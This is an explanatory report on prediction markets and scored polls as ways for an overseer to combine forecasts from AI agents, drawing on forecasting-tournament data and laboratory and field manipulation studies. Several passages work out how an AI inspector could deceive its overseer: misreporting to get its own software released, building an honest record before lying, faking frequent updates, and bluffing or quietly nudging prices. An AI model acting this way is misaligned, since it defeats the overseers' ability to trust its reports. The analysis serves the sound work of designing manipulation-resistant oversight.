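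Suppose Alice's part is sound, so she knows the program will not fail. Raising the price from 25% to 50% as a bluff costs her 40.5. Half the time Bob then raises it to 75%, and she earns 138.6 by pushing it down to zero. Her expected profit from the bluff is 28.8, the same as she would have made by pushing the price to zero at once, so she has no reason to give up bluffing or to do it more often. This 28.8 is more than the 21.6 she would get from honesty if Bob trusted her, but less than the 34.7 she would get by waiting if this version of the game allowed it.

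### Substitutes and complements

Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less to a trader who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. The two tests were substitutes, and the two half-inspections were complements.

Chen and colleagues prove general results for two kinds of information. Signals are conditionally independent if, once the true answer is given, one trader's signal provides no clue to another's. For example, a batch of products is made from either good or bad materials, and each customer sees only whether their own item breaks. In this case, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium for any finite number of traders and trades. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no trader can improve on by changing only its own. Signals are unconditionally independent if one provides no clue to another when the answer is not given, as with votes that people cast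 independently and that together decide an election. Honest trading is then not an equilibrium if every signal always adds information to the others.

Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, were the first to work out what traders do instead when there are a finite number of trades in a known order. If traders are ranked by when they make their last trade, then in every equilibrium each trader withholds its information until the trader ranked just before it has finished. In one equilibrium, nobody reveals anything until their own final trade. The closing price still reflects all their information, but an overseer who needs an answer an hour before the close may see a price that has hardly moved.

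*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a short proof for the Alice-Bob-Alice game, using the fact that a trader's expected LMSR profit equals the information its trade adds to the price. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that if signals are complements in a stronger sense, traders delay in every equilibrium, whoever they are and whatever order they trade in. If signals don't meet this stronger condition, then for some group of traders and some trading order, no equilibrium is one of complete delay.

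Much real information falls between these cases. For example, two inspectors might run some of the same tests and look at different files. Alice may then do best by revealing only part of what she knows. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) treats her first trade as a choice of how much to disclose. It shows that the best disclosure plan she could commit to in advance is also part of an approximate equilibrium when she cannot commit.

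How the overseer divides up the work affects which case applies. If all the inspectors test the whole program, their findings are substitutes, and they have a reason to trade early. If each inspects a separate module with independent faults, they cover more code for the same effort, but their findings are complements, and they have a reason to wait.

One remedy is to give each agent a single trade in an assigned order. Since no agent trades again, each profits most by being honest. The order has to be assigned because agents with complementary information would each rather go second. The drawback is that an early trader can't respond to what it learns later. Another remedy is to shrink the payments as time passes. Chen and colleagues prove that with this discounting, the price in a market with unlimited trades and independent signals approaches the fully informed price at an exponential rate.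 When a trader has a lot to gain from waiting, the discounting has to be steep to make it reveal everything immediately. In the two-part example, waiting raises Alice's expected profit by 60%.

### Can everyone be honest and the price still be wrong?

Unlike in the cases so far, traders sometimes can't work out what the others have found from how they move the price. Suppose two modules each have an on/off switch, with all four combinations equally likely, and the program works only if the switches match. Alice sees one switch and Bob the other. Whatever they see, each believes there is a 50% chance that the switches match. If the price opens at 50%, neither has a reason to move it, although together they know the answer. A poll would do no better, because both would honestly report 50%, and no formula could recover the answer from those two numbers.

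*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) uses an example with the same structure to explain which claims can get stuck at the wrong price. A claim is non-separable if, under some shared prior belief, every trader expects it to be worth the same amount *v* whatever signal that trader has received, even though its true value might not be *v*. Otherwise, it is separable. The claim on matching switches is non-separable. The claim that pays only if both parts are defective is separable, because an inspector that finds its own part sound knows the claim is worthless and will sell at any price above zero. Any claim that pays in exactly one possible state of the world is also separable, as is any claim whose value is the sum of the traders' signals.

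Ostrovsky shows that if traders can keep trading at ever shorter intervals before a deadline, the price of a separable claim converges in every equilibrium to its value given all the traders' pooled information, even if the traders are few, large and strategic. The result holds for a market scoring rule based on any strictly proper rule, with or without discounting, and for a market with noise traders and competing market makers. For any non-separable claim, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

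The argument uses a hypothetical observer who sees every trade and knows every trader's strategy but has no private information. As trading continues, this observer's beliefs must settle. If they settle while still allowing for different values of the claim, separability implies that some trader has information that would let it profit by moving the price, and that this expected profit does not shrink to zero as the deadline approaches. A trader that never took the profit would not be maximising its earnings, so the observer's beliefs cannot settle this way in equilibrium.

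The result holds even when traders bluff or delay, because neither tactic can keep a profitable error in the price forever. It does not establish how long the correction takes. Ostrovsky proved that an equilibrium exists in a version of the noise-trader market with a limited set of possible trades, but he left open whether the undiscounted market scoring rule game always has one. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) add that small changes in traders' private information can make a separable claim non-separable. They address this by letting traders acquire more signals.

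An overseer can sometimes avoid a non-separable claim by asking a different question. In the switch example, it could open one market on "both on" and another on "both off". Each claim is separable, and the sum of their prices estimates the chance of a match.

Even when a claim is separable, a market may not pool all its traders' information if they fail to draw the right inferences from prices. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* used only separable claims, but the language models still fell well short of pooling all their information when it was harder to reason about.

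### Traders who are unsure of their own probabilities

In Ostrovsky's model, each trader assigns a single probability to every event. On a question with no close precedent, a trader might instead consider a range of probabilities reasonable and judge each trade by the least favourable of them. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) shows that it can stop a market from pooling traders' information even when the claim is separable.

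The paper's example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, with a cancelled vote as a third possible outcome. A claim pays 1 if Brexit wins and 0 otherwise. The first trader knows only whether the vote is cancelled. The second knows only whether the outcome is "No Brexit" or one of the other two. If Brexit wins and both traders have ordinary, precise beliefs, the first names a price above 0, which reveals that the vote took place. The second then knows that Brexit won and moves the price to 1.

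Now suppose the first trader is ambiguity-averse, the price opens at 0, and the range of probabilities the trader considers reasonable for Brexit includes zero. If the probability is zero, buying at any price above 0 loses money, so the trader leaves the price at 0. A trader who knew that the vote was cancelled would do the same, so the second trader learns nothing and, being equally cautious, also leaves the price alone. The market stays at 0 although the traders' combined information implies that the claim is worth 1. If the market had opened at 1, it would have pooled the information correctly, so an uninformed overseer can change the final answer just by choosing the opening price. Galanis and colleagues show that the failure can occur even when no one considers a probability of exactly zero, and even when the range of probabilities is very narrow. They saw both the failure and the effect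 of the opening price in laboratory markets.

They also propose a stricter class of claims, called strongly separable, that work despite ambiguity aversion. For instance, a claim might pay 3 for Brexit, 2 for No Brexit and 1 for a cancelled vote. If the first trader learns that the vote will take place, they value the claim at between 2 and 3, whatever they believe about the result. If they learn that it is cancelled, they value the claim at 1. The second trader can therefore always tell which signal the first received. However, no claim is strongly separable for every way of dividing information among traders, so the overseer would have to know roughly who knows what before designing one.

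### Bluffing and delay in the laboratory

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested the theory of bluffing and delay in laboratory markets with human participants. The markets used a market scoring rule, and participants' signals were substitutes in some markets and complements in others. In some markets, participants traded in a fixed order that they all knew in advance, and in others they could trade when they liked. Some participants reported probabilities directly, and others bought and sold claims.

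As the theory predicts, participants in the fixed-order markets delayed their trades more when they had complementary information, and prices took longer to reflect what everyone knew. But Jian and Sami found no support for the prediction that complementary information would also lead to more bluffing. Some participants may still have bluffed, since this result only compares the two kinds of market. It also fits the later result of Gao and colleagues, in which traders with independent signals keep quiet rather than trade in the wrong direction. Waiting is also simpler than bluffing, which requires a trader to risk money first and hope that someone follows.

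None of these predictions held up when participants could trade whenever they liked. The theory assumes that traders know who will trade after them, and without a set order they could not easily tell which trade would be their last. Markets with a fixed order pooled information more accurately. It made no significant difference whether participants reported probabilities or traded claims, which supports treating the two forms as the same mechanism. An overseer of AI agents can easily impose a fixed order, which would probably make the price more accurate but would also recreate the conditions under which people learned to wait.

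## How have the two compared in tests with people, including very small groups?

The largest direct test of whether markets or polls give more accurate probabilities came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions were mostly about geopolitics, such as whether North Korea would attempt a rocket launch before a given date. The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, randomly assigned its volunteers to an order-book market or a poll, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the method and not from who chose to use it.

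*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers two seasons of this experiment, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others worked in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the organisers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and then recalibrated the result. Atanasov, the study's lead author, wrote in Scientific American that polls reduced errors by 10 to 20 percent. Their lead was largest early in long-running questions.

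Other figures from the same project seem to favour markets. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes a summary in which markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and only teams of "superforecasters", the top 2% of the previous year's volunteers, beat the markets. The results probably differ because of the formula used to combine forecasts, since an unweighted poll also lost to the market in the randomised study.

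### How the formula works

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, describe a version of the formula that the organisers had tuned on an earlier year's forecasts. It uses only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question. It then gives each forecaster a weight between 0.1 and 1, depending on past Brier scores, and raises that weight to the fourth power. A forecaster with a weight of 0.5 therefore counts one-sixteenth as much as the best forecaster, and the worst counts one ten-thousandth as much. Finally, the formula replaces the weighted average *p* with

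*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

which pushes it away from 50%.

Suppose the three software inspectors report 40%, 50% and 90%. The inspector that reported 40% has the best record and gets a weight of 1, while the other two get 0.5 each. The weighted average is 43%, and the last step moves it to 37%. An overseer that releases anything below 50% would release the software at 37%, but not at the simple mean of 60%.

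The last step, called extremising, corrects for each forecaster having only part of the evidence. In the earlier example, two inspectors run independent tests that are each right 80% of the time. If both tests find a fault, both inspectors report 80%, so the average is also 80%. Anyone who saw both results would say 94%, which is also what the formula gives. But if the two inspectors had run the same test, the right answer would still be 80%, and extremising would overshoot. How much to extremise depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, so an exponent fitted to hundreds of human volunteers could be badly wrong for three copies of one model.

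Atanasov writes that about twenty questions were enough to start giving better forecasters more weight. In an earlier example, it took 230 questions to be 95% sure which of two similar agents was better. Weighting takes far fewer because the weights only have to be right on average, across a crowd whose members differ a lot in skill, rather than for every pair.

The organisers also gave more weight to people who updated often and in small steps, because these people tended to be more accurate. A market can't give this habit extra weight until it has raised a trader's earnings. Markets also rely on traders to know when they have an advantage and should bet more, but people judge this poorly. In the polls, self-described experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than forecasters who rated their expertise modestly.

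### The same people trading and reporting

Dana and colleagues compared market prices with the traders' own stated beliefs. In the tournament's third year, 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions in an order-book market. Before placing each order, they had to state how likely they thought the event was. They therefore had the same information when they stated a probability as when they traded, including the current price and the best offers to buy and sell.

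The study reports Brier scores on a scale where lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Market prices averaged 0.227, while the simple mean of the stated probabilities did much worse, at 0.283. Using only recent statements improved the mean's score to 0.249, weighting people by their records improved it to 0.217, and extremising improved it to 0.210. This final score was better than the market's, but the difference was not statistically significant and was equivalent to putting 67.6% on the correct answer instead of 66.3%.

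Averaging the price with the weighted beliefs gave a stronger result. The average also scored 0.210, but it beat the price more consistently, on 85% of the questions, and this difference was significant. The stated beliefs must therefore have contained information that the price had missed. One likely reason is that an order reveals only part of what a trader thinks. An offer to buy at 60 cents shows that the buyer puts the probability above 60%, but not whether the buyer's estimate is 65% or 95%.

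Weighted beliefs had the biggest advantage over prices when a question was far from closing or trading was thin. In the first half of each question's life, the beliefs scored 0.232 and prices 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Prices also did worse when the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell was wide, which is a common sign of a thin market. By the study's regression estimates, prices do better just before a question closes, but a gap of about 21 cents on a one-dollar claim cancels that advantage.

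Dana and colleagues tested two explanations for why market prices were less accurate than reported beliefs early on, and found little support for either. The first was that traders dislike tying up their funds for months, which would keep prices away from 0 and 100 and so make the prices badly calibrated. But most of the beliefs' early advantage came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The second was that traders had placed informative orders that nobody accepted, but adding the beliefs attached to those orders did not improve the forecasts.

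The experiment does not show that a poll could have done as well without a market. People could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so their statements could draw on the information already in the price. They also had no reason to lie. Anyone who forecast at least 25 events received a $250 gift card, whatever their accuracy, and beyond that people competed for places on a leaderboard and in an elite group. An overseer could copy the design by asking AI agents for a probability with each trade, but an agent that was bluffing in the market would have good reason to state a false probability that matched its trades.

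### Smaller and better crowds

The 2024 study *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which Hanson summarises in his essay *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, used data from all four years of the tournament, covering about 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. An LMSR market was about as accurate as a weighted poll and more accurate than an order-book market, mainly when there were few traders. Hanson is not a neutral reader, since he invented the LMSR, but the result makes sense because an automated market maker always offers a price. The study also found that extremising improved market prices, which it had not done in Dana and colleagues' data.

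Choosing the right people mattered more than choosing between the LMSR and a weighted poll. Selecting the most accurate 2% of one year's participants and using only their forecasts in later years improved accuracy by roughly 14 to 18 percent, whether a market or a poll had identified them. Skill on these questions was fairly stable, and Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next.

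However, a market restricted to experts has a funding problem. Hanson points out that winning speculators make most of their profits from less skilled traders. Without those traders, experts have much less to gain from finding new information, unless someone subsidises the market. Hanson also worries about who would decide which traders count as elite, so he prefers open participation for public institutions. He is more willing to restrict participation in a market run for a private owner, whose position is closer to that of an overseer choosing its own AI inspectors.

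Selecting or weighting agents by their records assumes that an agent that was accurate before will keep reporting what it believes. That was a reasonable assumption for volunteers forecasting foreign elections, most of whom wanted only a good score from the result. These studies measured accuracy among mostly honest people, and none tested an agent that forecasts honestly to build up a record and then lies on the one question it cares about. In the example above, the inspector that reported 40% has 89% of the total weight because of its record. If it reported 0% instead, the final estimate would fall from 37% to less than 1%, while a simple mean would fall from 60% to 47%. An agent that knew the formula rewarded frequent small updates could also make them without learning anything.

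### Groups of three

The tournament crowds had hundreds of members, while an overseer may have only a few independent inspectors. In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008) tested groups of three Caltech students in the laboratory, giving them an easy problem or a hard one.

In the easy problem, the experimenters randomly picked one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four tosses of the chosen coin, and the group had to estimate the chance of heads on another toss. The hard problem used three coins in an unknown order. Tossing all three had eight possible results, from three heads to three tails. Two of the coins landed heads equally often, and students could tell them apart only because one tended to match the third coin. Each student saw three to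 seven tosses of the full set.

The groups used four mechanisms: an order-book market, a market scoring rule, a pari-mutuel market, and an iterated poll. In a pari-mutuel market, the system used at racetracks, people buy tickets on each outcome and the holders of winning tickets share the pool. In the iterated poll, also known as the Delphi method, each student submitted probabilities for all the outcomes, saw the group's average, and revised, for five rounds of reports in total.

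The researchers compared each group's final probabilities with those a perfect reasoner would have calculated from all three students' tosses. The table gives the average distance between the two, and two other measures for the hard problem. A trial is one complete run of a mechanism on a fresh set of tosses.

| Mechanism | Error, easy problem | Error, hard problem | Hard trials that moved in the wrong direction | Hard trials that beat ignoring the tosses |
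|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-book market | 0.26 | 0.70 | 13 of 32 | 0% |
| Market scoring rule | 0.42 | 0.53 | 7 of 32 | 25% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.30 | 0.61 | 7 of 23 | 4% |
| Iterated poll | 0.27 | 0.42 | 3 of 32 | 31% |

In the easy problem, the order book and the poll were about equally accurate. In the hard one, the poll was clearly more accurate than the order book, but its lead over the market scoring rule could easily have been chance. The pari-mutuel market has only 23 hard trials in the fourth column because nobody bought tickets in the other nine.

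The last column shows how often each method beat the starting forecast that someone who understood the set-up but had seen no tosses could have worked out. In the hard problem, the order-book market never beat it, and the poll beat it less than a third of the time. So the poll won partly because it worsened the starting forecast less than the market did.

These figures come from slides on preliminary results. *Prediction Markets*, a 2010 article by Healy, Linardi, Lowery and Ledyard, has the same main finding, that the iterated poll outperforms the order book when information is complex. The evidence is still thin because each set of 32 trials came from only four groups. Each group stayed together for eight trials, so the trials were not independent. The comparison between the poll and the order book is the most reliable because the same groups used both, while different groups used the market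 scoring rule.

### Why did the order book do so badly?

With eight claims to trade, the students gave each one too little attention. They made 2.6 trades per minute in the hard problem and 5 in the easy one, and almost half of the hard-problem trades were in the two most popular claims. They also missed easy profits. The chance of three tails was 32% whatever the order of the coins, so anyone could have calculated it from the instructions. Yet the order-book price was further from 32% on average than the estimate from any other mechanism. The shortage of attention gets worse quickly as questions are combined. One setting in *An Experimental Test of Combinatorial Information Markets* had eight yes-or-no variables, and therefore 256 possible outcomes, with only six participants.

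An AI agent could keep track of eight prices, or 256, much more easily than a student could, so the order book's disadvantage in tests with people may shrink when the traders are language models. Healy and colleagues also suggest other causes, which have more to do with incentives.

The subsidy may explain some of the poll's advantage. The poll and the market scoring rule together paid out an average of 35 cents per student per trial in the hard problem, while the order book only moved money between students. The slides don't establish whether the improvement was worth the cost.

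Participants may also have tried to deceive each other. Healy and colleagues counted those who first moved the estimate away from the fully informed answer and later moved it back, as a bluffer would. They found 14 in the order-book market, 12 in the pari-mutuel market, 5 with the market scoring rule and 3 in the poll. Some of these people may have only been correcting a mistake, but the counts fit the incentive to bluff under each mechanism.

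Averaging also helped the poll. In the hard problem, the last individual report had a worse than average error in 21 of 32 trials, but the group's final estimate had one in only 8. Under the market scoring rule, the last report is the final estimate, so a late mistake stands unless someone has time to correct it. This may explain why the market scoring rule did worst in the easy problem, although the LMSR did well in the tournament, where questions stayed open for months.

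### Paying everyone for the group's average

The students in the poll did not receive separate scores. Everyone in a group received the same payment, based on the group's final average. For the eight-outcome problem, it was

ln(*P*) − ln(1/8) dollars,

where *P* is the average probability that the group gave to the outcome that occurred. A group that gave every outcome an equal chance earned nothing, and one that put an average of 50% on the correct outcome earned each member about $1.39.

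This rule gave the students a common goal, because an error in the average reduced everyone's reward by the same amount. No student could gain by misleading the others, and all had good reason to share what they knew, unlike the forecasters on public platforms who withheld comments to protect their rankings. This is the arrangement described earlier, in which the three inspectors are on one team from the start.

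However, the rule rewards an accurate average, not an honest report. Suppose a student in the final round believes the chance of heads is 60% and expects the other two to report 50%. An honest report of 60% would give an average of 53%, so the student does better by reporting 80%, which brings the average to 60%. An overseer reading the individual reports would mistake that 80% for a confident belief. If the students had already shared all their information and agreed on 60%, they could all report it honestly and the average would be 60%.

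Shared pay doesn't guarantee that the group will pool its information. Healy and colleagues note that the game has many equilibria in which the group pools all its information, but also "babbling" equilibria in which it pools almost none. Suppose everyone's early reports are unrelated to the tosses they saw. The others are then right to ignore these reports, so no one gains by making an early report informative, and each student reaches the final round knowing only what they saw at the start. The payment rule alone cannot move the group to a better equilibrium, although students in the experiment seem mostly to have tried to communicate.

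In a group of thirty with a common score, a member also loses very little by skipping its inspection, because its report barely moves the average. The overseer can't tell from the common score who skipped. With separate scores, each agent takes the full loss from its own bad report, and the overseer can build up the individual records that the tournament formula relied on. Healy and colleagues' result therefore applies mainly to small teams with shared pay, and much less to a poll of rivals scored separately.

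### How much should a trade move the price?

An overseer that wants a market with only a few participants would probably use a market scoring rule, which Hanson designed partly for thin markets. With the LMSR, the overseer must still choose *b*, which determines how far a given trade moves the price.

Suppose the market opens at 50%, and three agents with $10 each all believe that a fault is 90% likely.

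| *b* | Overseer's maximum loss | Price after one agent trades | Price after all three trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.93 | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | $69.31 | 55% | 63% |
| 1,000 | $693.15 | 50.5% | 51.5% |

With *b* at 10, the market is cheap, and the agents can bring the price to their shared belief. But a single mistaken agent with $10 could just as easily have pushed the opening price down to 18%. With *b* at 1,000, no agent can do much harm, but all three together barely move the price, to 51.5%, which the overseer could mistake for real uncertainty. A larger *b* also costs more.

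When *b* is small, trading profits may not cover the cost of any research. An agent whose inspection moves its belief from 50% to 80% expects to earn about 0.19*b* by trading on what it found. With *b* at 10, that is $1.93, so a $5 inspection isn't worth doing. It becomes worthwhile when *b* is above 26, provided the agent can afford the trade. With *b* at 26, moving the price to 80% would cost about $24, and an agent with only $10 would have to stop at 66%.

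The overseer can solve the budget problem by giving the agents more money or credits. How far an agent can move the price depends on its budget divided by *b*, so doubling both leaves the price movements unchanged and doubles the reward for research. But an agent with enough money to correct a bad price alone can also spoil a good one. Fixing the price then requires another agent with the knowledge, money and time to trade against it. Adding agents makes this more likely only if they have independent information, which thirty copies of one model may not.

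A poll with separate scores doesn't require choosing *b*, but the formula for combining the reports involves a similar compromise. A simple mean of three reports limits the effect of any one mistake to a third of its size, but it also limits the influence of an inspector that has found a fault the others missed. If the other two report 40% and 50%, that inspector's 90% raises the mean only from 45% to 60%.

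## Can one agent push the result towards the answer it wants?

In the earlier example, the inspector whose honest estimate was 90% had written the software and got it released by reporting 0%, which brought the mean of the three reports below 50%. A smaller lie would have been enough, since any report below 60% keeps the mean below 50% if the other two honestly report 40% and 50%. Under the quadratic rule with payments multiplied by *k*, reporting 59% lowers the inspector's expected score by 0.19*k*, compared with 1.62*k* for reporting 0%. It gains by reporting 59% if the release is worth more to it than 0.19*k*.

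To move the mean of *n* reports by *m*, one agent must misreport by *nm*, which lowers its expected score by 2*kn*²*m*². Doubling the number of agents quadruples this loss for the same shift. With enough agents the shift becomes impossible, because no agent can misreport by more than 100 percentage points, and so none can move the mean by more than 100/*n* points.

If the result is the median, the other reports limit how far one inspector can move it. The median of the three honest reports is 50%. The 90% inspector can lower it to 49% by reporting 49%, but the inspector loses 0.34*k by doing so. Even a much lower report can't bring the median below 40%, the lower of the other two reports.

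### The price of moving a market

Suppose an LMSR market with *b* at 100 stands at 50%, which is the right probability given everything the agents know. An agent that wants the overseer to see 90% must buy about 220 claims on a fault, at a cost of about 161. The claims pay 220 if there is a fault and nothing otherwise, so the agent either gains 59 or loses 161, an expected loss of about 51.

Smaller pushes are much cheaper. Moving the price from 50% to 60% takes an outlay of 22, and the expected loss is only 2. All these figures are proportional to *b*.

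An agent that believes 50% and reports 90% in a poll expects to lose 51, the same as in the market, if the overseer scores it by the logarithmic rule and multiplies payments by 100. The lie moves the market's estimate by 40 percentage points, but it moves the mean of a three-agent poll by 13. In the market, other agents can correct this by moving the price back.

A trader can also mislead the overseer with a very small trade. Suppose the 90% inspector trades last and finds the price at 50%. If it trades honestly, it moves the price to 90% and earns 37 on average. If it instead moves the price down to 49%, it spends only 2, and the overseer releases the software. Almost all of the cost is the profit it gave up, so there is no large, suspicious trade to notice. In a poll, the inspector would have had to put a false number on record.

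### What does it take to correct the price?

If a manipulator has moved the price from 50% to 90%, an agent that knows 50% is right can expect to make 51 by moving it back, which is what the manipulator expects to lose. In a 2009 model by Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea, a manipulator can make the price more accurate, because these profits give other traders a reason to become informed.

An agent can profit from correcting the price only if it knows the price is wrong. When the price jumps from 50% to 90%, other traders can't tell whether the buyer found a fault or just wants the overseer to think so. Suppose half of such jumps come from inspectors whose evidence justifies 90%, and half come from manipulators with no evidence, when the price should have stayed at 50%. The other traders should then push the price back only to 70%. A manipulator therefore still moves the price by 20 points,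 and an honest inspector also moves it by only 20 points when the evidence justifies 40.

The correction also takes money. Moving the price from 90% back to 50% requires 59. Three agents with 10 each could bring it down only to 67%, and it would take six to reach 50%. The overseer could cap the size of trades, as Huang and Shoham proposed in 2014 for manipulators who don't care about profit. But Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, point out that a cap may also stop honest traders from revealing their full beliefs.

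Finally, someone has to be able to trade after the manipulator. Letting each agent trade only once, in a fixed order, removes the incentive to bluff, but it also means nobody can correct the price after the last trader moves it. An overseer could reduce this risk by closing the market at a random moment or by using an average of recent prices, though an average would also give less weight to late evidence.

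### Experiments with paid manipulators

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested manipulation in a laboratory market for a claim that would pay one of three amounts. They told each half of the traders a different amount that it would not pay. In some markets, they also gave certain traders a bonus that rose with the median trading price, so these traders wanted prices to be high. The other traders knew which way the bias ran and allowed for it, and prices were as accurate as in the markets without bonuses.

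In 2007, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who watched the market and guessed whether the claim would pay 100 or nothing. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value, which the experimenters had chosen without regard to the truth. The manipulators tried to move prices but did not make the observers less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave the manipulator more advantages. Eight traders used an order-book market to trade a claim worth 100 or nothing, and each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the market and divided a budget between the two outcomes, under a proper scoring rule. A single manipulator knew the true outcome and held a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the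 wrong outcome, not on trading gains or losses.

Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the value that a perfect reasoner would have calculated from all eight clues. In a second session, where traders had more cash, the correlation was 0.59. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02, so prices no longer reflected the traders' information. Inexperienced forecasters did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

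The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, although they had no reason to try. The expected loss of 51 in the LMSR example assumes that the manipulator makes only one bad trade, but a manipulator that knows the answer can also make profitable trades against people it has misled.

Deck and colleagues found that unfilled orders remained informative. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The number of offers to buy minus the number of offers to sell still helped to distinguish the two outcomes, and the best-paid forecasters followed it. A manipulator who knew this could place misleading offers too. An overseer using a basic LMSR market would not have this signal, because every trade goes through at once and no offers are left waiting. The evidence comes from one session per condition,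 with only 16 manipulated periods, so it shows that manipulation can work but not how often it would.

### When decision-makers suspect manipulation

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) also tested how decision-makers respond to prices they have reason to doubt. In each market, one of three possible states was true. The experimenters told four of the eight traders that one of the other two states was false, and told the other four that the remaining one was false. Traders then bought and sold three claims, one for each state. Four other participants, the managers, saw the trades and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it didn't, and earned 100 if the managers chose to do nothing. In some markets, two of the traders would each receive 1,000 if the managers chose the policy for the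 state those two knew to be false.

When there were no manipulators, the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets. This fell to 75% when everyone knew manipulators were present, and to 68% when the others knew only that there was a 50% chance they were. The two manipulators earned an average of 605 and 667 in these conditions, compared with the 250 they could have expected if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

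Suspicion alone also reduced managers' earnings. In markets that had no manipulators but might have had some, a manager who always voted for the highest-priced state would have earned 374 on average. The managers' actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less. Prices in these markets were as good a guide to the truth as in markets that everyone knew had no manipulators, but more managers chose the safe option.

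Even with manipulators present, managers would have earned more on average by following the highest price than by taking the safe 100, because the highest price was right more often than the 62.5% of the time needed to break even. Their actual votes earned less than the safe option would have. Some managers voted for the manipulators' policy, and others rejected prices that were correct. They could have used the gap between prices as a guide, since the highest price was right in 25 of the 28 manipulated markets where it was at least four times the second highest.

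### Why some manipulators succeeded

In the 2006 experiment, everyone knew that manipulators wanted higher prices, so traders could allow for the bias. In the two later experiments, the direction of the manipulation depended on facts the other traders didn't have. Similarly, an overseer's other inspectors might guess that a program's author wants it released and allow for that, but they couldn't allow for a stake they didn't know about.

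The later manipulators also had less to lose relative to what they could win. Deck and colleagues removed trading losses from the manipulators' pay. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, a trader's starting cash and claims were worth 250 in total, a quarter of the prize for misleading the managers. The 2006 manipulators bore their own trading losses, so each would have preferred to let the others pay for the manipulation.

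How the experimenters distributed the information also mattered. Suppose the true state is Y, and the manipulators know that it isn't X but buy X anyway. The four traders who know only that it isn't Z see demand for both X and Y, and can't tell which buyers are honest. The two honest traders who share the manipulators' information can work out the answer, because they know it isn't X and can infer from Z's low price that it isn't Z. But the two manipulators have as much money as these two traders, and the other four don't know whether to buy X or Y, so in theory X and Y end up at the same price. In practice, the true state's price usually stayed higher, but not by enough to reassure the managers.

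A market with three AI inspectors may be more like these later experiments than the 2006 one. If only one inspector has examined a module, nobody else has the information to correct that inspector's trades, however much money they have.

### Small pushes in 817 live markets

Field evidence from ordinary manipulation attempts is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the price would have been without them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem by placing random bets on Manifold, where users trade with an automated market maker in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or leave it alone. The bets were based on no information, and none cost more than the equivalent of $2.

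The $2 bets created a 10-point gap between the average price in the markets they pushed up and in those they pushed down. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests why. Traders who dislike risk won't stake everything on correcting a price, and some take the new price as evidence and change their own beliefs. In a simulation with eleven traders who ignore the price when forming their beliefs, only about 40% of a push disappears. If traders adopt the price as their belief, none of it disappears. The correction is stronger when there are more traders and when their initial beliefs are closer.

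The markets that best resisted manipulation were mostly those the model predicts. The table compares the gap that remained after a week, in percentage points. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the feature were irrelevant.

| Feature | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 4% |
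| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10% |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 6% |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7% |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 19% |

The evidence for most of these differences is weak, and because nobody assigned the features at random, they may not be what protected the markets. Still, the Metaculus result makes sense, because traders who can see an independent forecast have less need to learn from the price. An overseer could provide something similar by collecting a scored report from each agent before that agent sees the market.

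Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, only 37% of the push had disappeared after a week. Rasooly and Rozzi then repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, with pushes of 4 points that cost $15.72 on average. The effect of these pushes shrank substantially over six days but did not disappear.

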